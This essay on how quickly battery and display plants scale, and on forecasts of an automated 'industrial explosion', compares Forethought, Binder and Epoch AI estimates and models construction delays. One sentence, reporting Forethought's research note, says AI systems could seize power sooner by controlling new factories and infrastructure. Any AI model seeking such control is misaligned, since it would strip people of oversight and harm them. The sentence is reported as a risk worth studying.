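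Forecasts based on announced plants need a similar correction. According to a press release that Hendy cites, the research firm IHS predicted that capacity at Gen 10 and above would grow by 59% a year to 2022, a rate that doubles capacity every 1.5 years. Hendy found that display makers build about half of what they announce, and BOE's and TCL's four fabs amount to a similar share of these plans, 57%. Some battery makers have also cut their plans, including PowerCo at Salzgitter and Ford in Michigan.

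When a company buys an existing plant, its own capacity grows but the industry's doesn't, as when TCL bought Samsung's fab in Suzhou. CATL made no material acquisitions in 2025 and relies mainly on plants it builds itself, so purchases don't inflate its recent growth.

These four fabs are weak evidence of how fast the display industries of South Korea and Taiwan grew in their boom years. Those countries started with smaller sheets and much less capacity, so their growth rates could have been higher even if they built fewer square metres a year.

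### What ended the fast phases?

A company can stop growing because it runs out of buyers or because it can't build any faster. Plant utilisation helps show which. If plants are partly idle and unsold stock is piling up, the company probably lacks orders. If plants are running at full capacity and customers are still waiting, the limit is more likely to be construction, machines or staff.

By this test, CATL slowed down after 2022 mainly because it had too few orders. Its utilisation fell from 95% in 2021 to 83% in 2022 and 76% in 2024, when it could have made up to 160 gigawatt-hours more without opening another line. Capacity under construction had already fallen from 112% of operating capacity at the end of 2020 to 39% at the end of 2022.

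Even if CATL could have kept growing at its fastest rate, it would soon have run out of buyers. Two more years at that rate would have given it about 2,200 gigawatt-hours of capacity in 2024, but the world used only about 1,200 gigawatt-hours of batteries in electric vehicles and energy storage that year.

CATL's plants ran at nearly full capacity in 2025, so capacity probably limited its output. The company couldn't add more immediately, because plants take time to build and it had started relatively few while it had capacity to spare. At the end of the year it had 321 gigawatt-hours under construction. If it finishes it all within a year, its capacity will grow by 42%, a rate that would double it in two years. If construction takes two years, capacity will be on pace to double in four years.

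Display makers also ran short of profitable orders. BOE and TCL filled their first Gen 10.5 fabs during the 2019 glut, so they could evidently build fabs faster than the market needed them.

Old capacity makes such gluts last longer. Hendy found that owners usually close a fab only after trying to win orders from rivals, find new markets or convert the fab to another kind of display. A glut in one kind of panel can therefore spread to others before much capacity disappears.

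Companies sometimes keep building for a while despite a shortage of buyers. According to the IEA, many producers of battery cathode material were making losses in 2025 but still expanding. They may have hoped to outlast their competitors.

### How much faster could they have grown?

When capacity stops growing because there are too few buyers, the earlier growth rate is only a lower bound on what was feasible. CATL showed that a battery company could double its capacity in ten months, and it might have grown faster if it had been sure of selling everything it made. This matters for the idea of an industrial explosion, because factories that make machines for more factories would create much of their own demand.

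However, this lower bound applies to a company of CATL's size at the time and may not hold for the whole industry. CATL had to add about 320 gigawatt-hours in two years. If the world industry had grown at the same rate from its 2024 level of about 3,100 gigawatt-hours, it would have had to add more than 14,000. CATL could also buy machines and hire engineers that might otherwise have gone to its rivals. The industry as a whole could not grow that way, so the makers of coating and winding machines would have had to expand just as quickly.

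Lithium mining could also have limited battery production. Lithium prices peaked in 2022, at the end of CATL's fastest stretch of growth. In early 2026 they were still about 70% below that peak, even after more than doubling in a year. The high price in 2022 suggests that lithium was already scarce when battery makers were growing fastest, so building more plants might have added few extra batteries.

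CATL's growth in 2021 is probably the best evidence of how fast a battery company can expand when demand is strong. Its capacity grew by 146% that year, and its plants ran at 95% of capacity, so it had good reason to add lines as quickly as it could. But CATL had chosen the size of those projects in 2019 and 2020, before it knew how strong demand would be, and it might have started more of them if it had known.

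The lower bound on growth is much lower for the industry as a whole. Sales of electric-vehicle batteries doubled about every 1.6 years from 2020 to 2024. By 2024, battery sales for vehicles and storage together were only about 40% of world capacity, so manufacturers could probably have supplied more if demand had been higher. It is hard to say how much more, because some of the unused capacity was in plants still struggling to make good cells.

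## How fast do forecasters think automated industry could double?

Battery and display makers needed human workers to expand, since there is little point in doubling the number of machines without more people to run them. They also often slowed down because they ran short of customers. In an industrial explosion, a shortage of workers or customers wouldn't hold industry back much, because industry would build robots to do the work and automated factories would buy from each other.

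In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give several reasons the speed matters. A fast industrial explosion could give the leading country a decisive military advantage before its rivals could respond. It would supply more energy and computer chips for AI. It could also let AI systems seize power sooner, since many ways of doing so depend on controlling new factories and other infrastructure.

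### Forethought: how long do machines take to pay for themselves?

Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, but private business capital in the United States comes to about $27 trillion, so it must mean trillions.) If factories made only new factories and machines, they would reproduce their own value in

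5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This is a simplification, because new machines could start producing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, the capital would double in 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. But machines wear out, and if companies had to replace 8% of their capital each year, doubling would take about 1.7 years.

The researchers then adjust the two-year estimate for things the ratio leaves out. They treat construction time as a small problem, because companies have built ambitious factories in under a year. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect robots to offset this by costing less and working day and night. They also think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This last adjustment is the least certain, and without it the estimate stays at about two years.

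As a check, they work out how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly calculates a payback time of under six months, and adds that outside investors could make the number of robots grow even faster.

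Payback time is a better guide to demand for robots than to how quickly they could be made. Forethought points out that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks. Allowing for that raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human office work and engineering brings it back to about one. Wages would probably fall as robots multiplied, which would also lengthen the payback time. The researchers give this method less weight. For the first doublings in the real world, they estimate about one year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of one appendix.

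The forecasters expect growth to speed up as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. They estimate from past cost declines in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, and the time per doubling halves after every three. The first three then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After 15 doublings, or a little under six years, the next would take about 11 days.

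Forethought suggests a limit of days or weeks per doubling because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can multiply this quickly, but they don't have to make computer chips or steel. The 15 doublings would also multiply the number of robots by more than 30,000, so a shortage of almost any material could stop growth first.

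### Binder: an economy that makes mostly machines

Forethought's ratio covers only manufacturing, but a factory also needs ore, electricity and a building. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) includes these by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

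His method is easiest to see in an economy with a single product. Suppose that making one unit a year uses up 0.4 units as materials and 0.1 to replace worn-out equipment. The other half can become new equipment. If it takes one unit of equipment to make one unit a year, output grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years. With many industries, the corresponding equation is

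x − Ax − Dx = gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry, A the materials they use, D the replacements and B the equipment they need. A computer finds the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate, g.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how costs and delays change the result. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and the doubling times are calculated from his growth rates.

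| What the calculation includes | Years to double with today's operating hours | Years to double with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These figures agree with the essay's main result of a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years with delays. The essay also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Reinvesting half roughly halves the growth rate, so the same economy would double in about ten months if it reinvested everything. The 20-month figure seems to leave out construction delays, or to be based on machines that hardly ever stop.

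The essay is also more optimistic than the series about how the cost of automation affects growth. Binder writes there that making robots and chips ten times as expensive wouldn't slow growth significantly. In the series, the same change lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with factories running day and night, which is still very fast growth but a significant slowdown.

In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from under 5% to almost 20%, while robots make up only 1.4%. The need for so much machinery and construction explains why Binder's economy takes about a year to double, even though he calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks.

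All of these results depend on AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, including physical work through robots. Binder says current systems aren't close to this. He assumes no other new technology, which makes the estimate conservative in one respect. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he considers how much faster growth could be if companies redesigned production for robots, for example by leaving out equipment that only people need.

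#### Getting from today's economy to that one

A country can't start growing at the maximum rate immediately, because it has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. He uses energy output to measure progress, since every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply.

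With half of output available for investment and a half-year construction delay, energy output takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 to double again. The number of robots starts near zero and passes 20 million in about four years. In a simpler version of the model, the initial investment matters little. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into automated industry each year, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%.

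### Denain and Rivière: robots made by people

In a forecast for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how quickly companies could make more robots if robots suddenly became much more useful. They assume people run the factories and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots.

The forecasters estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Continuing that trend would give about 75 million a year by 2031, but they don't trust this projection, because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide. Companies made about 81,000 of them, mostly for inspection and surveillance, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, the oldest of the three products, was doubling only every eight years.

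Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a surge in demand could speed this up. The last column converts their growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
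| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 2.5 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. Output of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the same change would raise that to 3.2- to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. This method is rough. In the Second World War, governments could order car factories to make tanks and planes, so production could grow faster than companies could build new plants. But demand for a robot that could do most manual work might exceed demand for any of these products.

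The time needed to build new factories sets a minimum delay. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one would take six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant could take six to ten months. They calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

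For that calculation, Denain and Rivière assume that Agility Robotics' RoboFab can make 6,000 humanoids a year, at least 12 times its current output of 150 to 500. The factory's target is 10,000. If it got no further than 500, making 10 million robots a year would take about 240 of those Texas-sized factories. RoboFab's output may be low simply because it has few orders, but that output is no evidence that 6,000 is realistic.

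Parts could also run short, especially precision reducers. These are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year, one of the main types, and each robot needs six. Even if robot makers got them all, that would be enough for

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

about 30 times the 2025 output. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would lower the limit. But reducers don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière think that a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

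If the surge came at the end of 2027, the forecasters consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. To reach those levels from about 200,000 a year in 2027, output would have to double every six to twelve months.

### Why do the estimates differ?

| Estimate | What grows | Who does the work | Starting point | Doubling time |
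|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Robots and other machines | Robots and AI | Today's technology | About a year, later perhaps days or weeks |
| Binder, steady growth | All physical output | Robots and AI | An economy already built for growth | About a year, or under two with delays |
| Binder, transition | Energy output | Robots and AI | Today's US economy | About four years, then about two |
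| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids made per year | People | Today's robot industry | Six to twelve months until 2030 |

Human workers could double robot production faster than robots could double the economy, because a single product can grow quickly by drawing on the rest of the economy. A robot maker can buy steel, hire people from car plants and connect to an existing power grid. When the whole economy doubles, the steel mills and power stations have to double too.

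Binder's one-year and four-year figures don't conflict either, because the economy has to spend the first few years building the industries that make machines. He notes that his robot numbers are at first broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's. This is modest support for his model, since both forecasts could be wrong about how soon new factories work well.

None of these forecasts explicitly includes time for yield to rise in a new factory. Denain and Rivière time their best case, Tesla's Shanghai plant, only up to trial production. Their wartime figures do include slow starts, because those figures are based on finished planes and tanks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows an average of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which covers construction, transport, installation and commissioning.

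Forethought and Binder include some scrap because their data come from real factories, but most of those factories are old. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all capacity is less than a year old. An economy full of young battery plants like LG's in Poland would therefore waste far more material than today's data imply. Robot assembly should waste less, since a worker can often repair a badly assembled robot.

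### Objections and replies

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder replies in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that they are in effect predicting that AI won't automate all work, and he accepts that they may be right. So his calculation can't settle the disagreement. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers little evidence of how likely it is. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were similarly cautious in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). After weighing nine objections, they found explosive growth plausible but not something to be confident about.

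A few jobs that AI can't do might delay all the rest. Binder answers that people who lost other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. At his growth rates, even that small share of human tasks would limit production within about five years. His answer also depends on people switching jobs quickly. Battery specialists have needed years of training, though AI might teach them faster.

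In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He also said he hadn't studied the question in detail. The commenter wasn't persuaded that spending more could expand such a complex industry quickly enough.

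The commenter's doubt seems justified, because an industry's share of spending doesn't show how fast it can grow. ASML's planned expansion, for example, is far too slow to double the supply of EUV machines every year. Another commenter suggested using older kinds of chips, which don't need EUV. That could help with simple controllers, but running the AI on them would take more chips and electricity.

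Energy could be a more general limit. Binder calculates that a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would make solar power more expensive and growth slower, though nuclear power would need much less storage.

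Another reader asked who would buy so much output. Someone replied that automated factories could keep building for each other, or for governments in an arms race, whether or not consumers wanted more. The reader thought this was too unusual to count as normal economic growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people could use at least three doublings. But they would need the income to buy it, and many might lose their wages to robots.

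Governments could also forbid the factories. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. CATL's experience partly supports him, since the company can build in Spain even if Hungary blocks its expansion in Debrecen. But it would still have to wait for permits and trained people in a more willing country.

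## Which delays could automation shorten?

Binder's model of an automated economy assumes short construction delays, so the delays barely lengthen the economy's doubling times. Real plants often take years to fill. How much such a delay matters depends on how fast industry would otherwise grow.

### What a delay does to the doubling time

A small model makes the effect easier to see. It is only illustrative and doesn't come from any of the forecasters. Suppose that factories and machines produce a fraction a of their own value in new factories and machines each year, that their owners reinvest all of it, and that each new plant starts producing only after a delay of L years. If capital grows steadily at a continuous rate g, then

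g = a × exp(−gL).

The plants that open today are the ones companies paid for L years ago, when they had less capital. The factor exp(−gL) is the capital stock at that time as a share of today's. With no delay, this factor equals 1 and capital grows at the full rate a.

The third column below uses a = 0.48, the ratio of output to capital used in Forethought's estimate for American manufacturing. The last column uses twice that ratio.

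| Delay | Growth rate when a = 0.48 | Doubling time when a = 0.48 (years) | Doubling time when a = 0.96 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Nine months | 37% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Two years | 28% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Five years | 19% | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Machines that are twice as productive halve the doubling time if there is no delay, but shorten it by only about a quarter if the delay is five years. Cutting that delay to two years would shorten the doubling time slightly more than the more productive machines would.

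The model leaves out wear, shortages and everything people consume. If 8% of capital wore out each year, the doubling time in the two-year case would be 3.1 years instead of 2.5. The model also gives all capital the same delay, although a new machine in an existing hall can start much sooner than a new plant. Each plant in the model reaches full output on its first day. If output instead rose evenly from the second year to the fourth, the doubling time would be about 2.9 years, the same as with a three-year delay. A slow ramp therefore has roughly the same effect as an added delay of half its length.

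### Four kinds of delay

The table gives a rough judgement of what very capable AI could do about each kind of delay, with and without robots as skilled as human workers.

| Delay | Examples | AI alone could shorten | Robots would add | Neither could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and diagnosis | Layouts, machine settings, causes of faults | Most of it | Faster trials | Trials of anything new |
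| Skilled hands on site | Building, fitting and repairing machines | Some, by coaching workers | Most of the rest | Waits for machines and parts |
| Physical waiting | Curing concrete, battery ageing, cell growth, stability tests, wafer processing | Queues, and waits caused by poor measurement | Little | The reactions themselves |
| Permission | Permits, inspections, customer approval, export licences | Paperwork | Almost nothing | Someone else's decision |

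### Design and diagnosis

Battery plants start production six to nine months late on average, according to McKinsey's *Gigafactory delivery on time*. One reason is that companies begin building before they have settled the product or the process. The best builders need 18 to 24 months from the start of construction, whereas the plants in Debrecen and Salzgitter took more than three years. Companies could probably avoid some of that gap without robots. McKinsey recommends software that generates hundreds of thousands of possible construction schedules and compares their predicted cost and length, but it gives no figure for the time saved.

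Companies also simulate factories before building them. *The Digital Twin Age* (Dean, 2025) describes how the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn planned a plant near Houston to assemble AI servers. Planners placed digital copies of the machines in a virtual hall and simulated the routes workers and robots would take. A manager at Nvidia, which sells the simulation software, forecast that the plant would come online in about seven months instead of the usual one to two years. Assembling servers is, however, much easier than making battery cells. Wistron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, says simulating a factory halved the time it took to bring the real one online.

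BMW's figures are more informative because they concern a single task. Before BMW makes a new model on an existing line, it has to check that the car will pass through without hitting anything. Workers used to guide a real car body along the line, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty the dip tanks in the paint shop. That took almost four weeks, while a simulation now takes three days, according to Schmerbeck in *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*, a company press release from June 2025. But clearances are among the easiest things to simulate because BMW can scan the line, whereas a scan can't show how a new oven will dry a battery coating.

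Other claims are less relevant to construction. Siemens designed its Nanjing factory virtually before building it, and Railway News' *Siemens Nanjing Plant* reports that the factory has cut its time to market by 33% and raised productivity by 14% since 2022, but these are improvements at a working plant. NVIDIA's *Foxconn Develops Physical AI-Enabled Smart Factories With Digital Twins* is more relevant to copying. It claims that a shared library of digital machines lets Foxconn duplicate lines between sites faster, but gives no figures. Dean also reports users' warning that simulations can create false confidence, because real events almost always include something the simulation left out.

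During a ramp, AI can help engineers choose what to try next. Fraunhofer recommends Bayesian optimisation, in which a program estimates how each setting affects the product and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks the next trial that should give either the most information or the best result. This takes fewer trials than working through the settings systematically, and engineers can start the program off with the causes and effects they already know. But a new line has produced very little data, so the program's estimates are least reliable early in the ramp, when the plant needs them most. Fraunhofer sells help with ramps and gives no measurements of the method's effect.

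Organisations that developed such software have reported some measured effects elsewhere. BMW Group says in *Advances in battery cell production* (2026) that AI models on trial at its Munich battery centre cut the time and material needed for individual process steps by more than half. The centre develops cells in small numbers, and BMW is still working on scaling the models up. UNIST, a South Korean university, says its software reduced defective batches at an 11.5-tonne industrial reactor to one-fifteenth of the earlier number. The software is designed to adapt when conditions drift as equipment ages or production grows. A copied line has a similar problem, because the old plant's settings are only nearly right for it.

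Predicting how a whole battery production line will perform is harder than improving one step. *Accelerating the battery revolution*, a review of AI in the battery industry, finds that AI still has limited ability to forecast reliability across the entire process and lists fragmented data as one of the barriers.

### Skilled hands

Fraunhofer expects Europe's battery industry to be short of about 100,000 skilled workers by 2030. Forethought thinks AI could make up for such shortages by directing people until robots are good enough. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The researchers estimate that this could double output per worker, that better management could triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these could multiply output by 12, which the researchers round down to ten.

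The estimate is speculative, partly because well-run firms may owe some of their lead to better machines. LG's remote help to its Polish plant in 2020 supports only a weaker version of the estimate, because some experienced people were still on site. AI coaching could probably let a few experts cover more sites long before it could replace all of them.

Construction robots already lay bricks, mark out floors and drive piles, but each machine does one job. Faster bricklaying would save little time at a high-tech plant, because the shell takes only about a quarter of the schedule at a display fab like TCL's t8. Robots would save more time if they could fit pipes and align and repair machines, since a large chip fab needs about 100,000 connections. They could also work through the night and, unlike people, wouldn't add moisture to a battery plant's dry room by breathing.

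These robots can't speed up much construction until there are many of them. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten factory building only after the first few waves of production, so people would have to build the first robot factories, at roughly today's speed.

### Physical waiting

Some waits exist because a reaction takes time, and others because people can't tell when it is safe to stop. AI can help mainly with waits caused by poor measurement or poor understanding.

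A battery's first charge can take up to a day. According to Fraunhofer FFB's project description *AIMACC*, manufacturers charge slowly because they don't know how much current a new material can stand. The project aims to control the charge in real time with AI. Merker, Blessing and colleagues (2025) have already cut the time by more than half, without reducing quality, by charging cells in pulses. The method also worked on larger cells of a type designed for plug-in hybrids. EVMagz's *German Research Institutes Complete ‘InForm’ Project* reports a similar reduction from pulsed charging. Once a faster procedure is known, a company can use it at every plant that makes the same cell, with or without AI.

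Shortening the first charge could make cells wear out sooner. *Systematic Feature Design for Cycle Life Prediction of Lithium-Ion Batteries During Formation* (2024) cites an experiment in which changing only the first-charge procedure made a twofold difference to how long cells lasted. Engineers normally find out how long cells last by charging and discharging them for several months, as Stock (2025) points out in *Data-Driven Analysis in the Cell Finalization of Lithium-ion Battery Production*.

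Predictive models could shorten those tests. Stock describes a 2019 study in which Severson and colleagues tested 124 LFP cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Using data from only the first 100 cycles, their best model predicted the cells' lifetimes with an error of about 9%. *Machine learning for battery quality classification and lifetime prediction using formation data* uses data from the first charge instead. Its models predicted lifetime with an error of 5 to 7% and put about 90% of cells in the right quality class.

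That accuracy would be very useful to an engineer comparing two procedures, but it isn't good enough for deciding which cells to sell. Suppose one cell in 1,000 is bad and a model judges 90% of good cells and 90% of bad cells correctly. On a line that makes 55,000 cells a day, the model would catch about 50 of the 55 bad ones and also reject about 5,500 good ones.

Factories usually store finished cells for two to four weeks to check for voltage loss, according to the Technical University of Munich. *Transient Self-Discharge after Formation in Lithium-Ion Cells* (Roth, 2023) gives two reasons for the wait. The protective film on the negative electrode is still growing, and lithium is still spreading into the edge of that electrode that extends beyond the positive one. Both processes can hide the small voltage loss caused by a real fault. In Roth's small laboratory cells, readings became reliable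 only after more than 50 hours. BMW hopes AI will make this storage largely unnecessary but hasn't yet shown that it can. Roth's result suggests that cutting storage to days is more realistic than cutting it to minutes.

Cutting the wait for each result to even a few days would help engineers learn much faster. With a three-day wait, they could run about 120 trials a year, one after another, compared with 13 when they wait four weeks.

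Drug makers have long shortened stability tests by storing samples at higher temperatures. If a medicine breaks down twice as fast for every 10°C rise, it breaks down 16 times as fast at 65°C as at 25°C, so six and a half weeks of storage can replace two years. Better models could make predictions of shelf life from these tests more reliable for tablets. They would help less with an antibody, because heat can unfold the protein and spoil it in ways that would never happen in a refrigerator.

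Prediction would help less with other waits. A wafer spends three months in a leading-edge chip fab, partly in queues that better scheduling could shorten, but it still has to go through every step. Automating the care of hamster cells would not make them multiply faster.

### Permission

AI could prepare applications much faster. An approval like Tesla's in Germany can run to thousands of pages, and AI could draft the application to fit local rules and find contradictions before an official did. McKinsey reports that equipment suppliers who don't know the local regulations can cause legal problems that add up to several months of delay. This kind of delay comes mostly from a lack of knowledge, so AI should be able to remove much of it.

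Officials could use AI too, and the FDA's quick authorisation of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine suggests that a normal review includes a lot of waiting. But the law sets the length of a public consultation, and opponents could use AI to write more objections. Better technology wouldn't have overcome the unwillingness of Hungary's new government to hand over the land for CATL's expansion. Nor would it let a buyer of Chinese winding machines know whether the supplier will need an export licence next year. Drug regulators require validation batches from each new site, and a customer such as Apple can reject a production line however quickly the manufacturer built it.

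### Would automated plants share what they learn?

Skills are easier to copy between machines than between people. CATL has to send about 2,000 people to Spain, but if an AI system learns to recognise a bad coating at one plant, its owner can copy the system to every other plant the same day. Copying skills this way would remove much of the problem of tacit knowledge, and it is the strongest reason to expect automated factories to multiply faster than today's.

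A company still has to connect the software to each plant. In an example from Fraunhofer, one system records a machine's speed as 90 metres a minute, and another records it under a different name as 1.5 metres a second. People have to reconcile these records by hand, usually when they are busiest starting up the machines. An operator may also notice a smell or a vibration that no sensor measures. Companies could fix both problems by standardising their plants, as Intel did.

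A fix that works at one plant may also do harm at another, and sharing it instantly would spread the harm. Intel's factories could all adopt a change within about a week, but the company first spent much longer testing it. AI could run those tests more efficiently, though some would still have to wait for finished chips. The first plant to use a new process has no earlier plant to learn from, so shared lessons help later copies of a factory more than the original.

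### Automating a process that doesn't work yet

Tesla got its Nevada plant running partly by automating less. A person can adjust to a part that arrives slightly crooked, but a specialised machine may stop, and rebuilding it can take months. Tesla's experience is good evidence against buying such machines before the process is stable, but weaker evidence against robots that could adapt as a person does, because their owner could reprogram them for a different task.

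Once a process is stable, it may need very little supervision. The Japanese company Fanuc has had robots assemble other robots unsupervised for up to 30 days. But battery plants show that removing manual work isn't enough to make a production ramp fast. Fraunhofer finds no manual work in the direct production steps, only in areas such as logistics and quality control. New plants still scrap a lot of their output, mostly because their operators haven't found the right settings yet. Adding robots wouldn't help them find those settings, but better diagnosis might.

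### Combining the savings

The imaginary 40-gigawatt-hour battery plant introduced at the start took 42 months from the decision to its first saleable cells and another 30 to reach full output. Counting half of that ramp-up, its delay is 57 months. The table shows what would happen if all capital took that long and automation then shortened one stage after another by assumed amounts.

| Change, added to those above | Delay (months) | Doubling time when a = 0.48 (years) |
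|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 3.6 |
| AI halves the ramp | 49.5 | 3.4 |
| Robots halve construction and installation | 39 | 3.0 |
| Officials grant permits in 3 months instead of 12 | 30 | 2.7 |

Together, these changes nearly halve the delay but shorten the doubling time by only a quarter. AI and robots would also raise *a* by reducing scrap and keeping machines running at night. If *a* doubled as well, the doubling time would fall to 1.8 years. Trial production and qualification take nine of the remaining 30 months, and much of that time is spent waiting for physical processes and customer approval.
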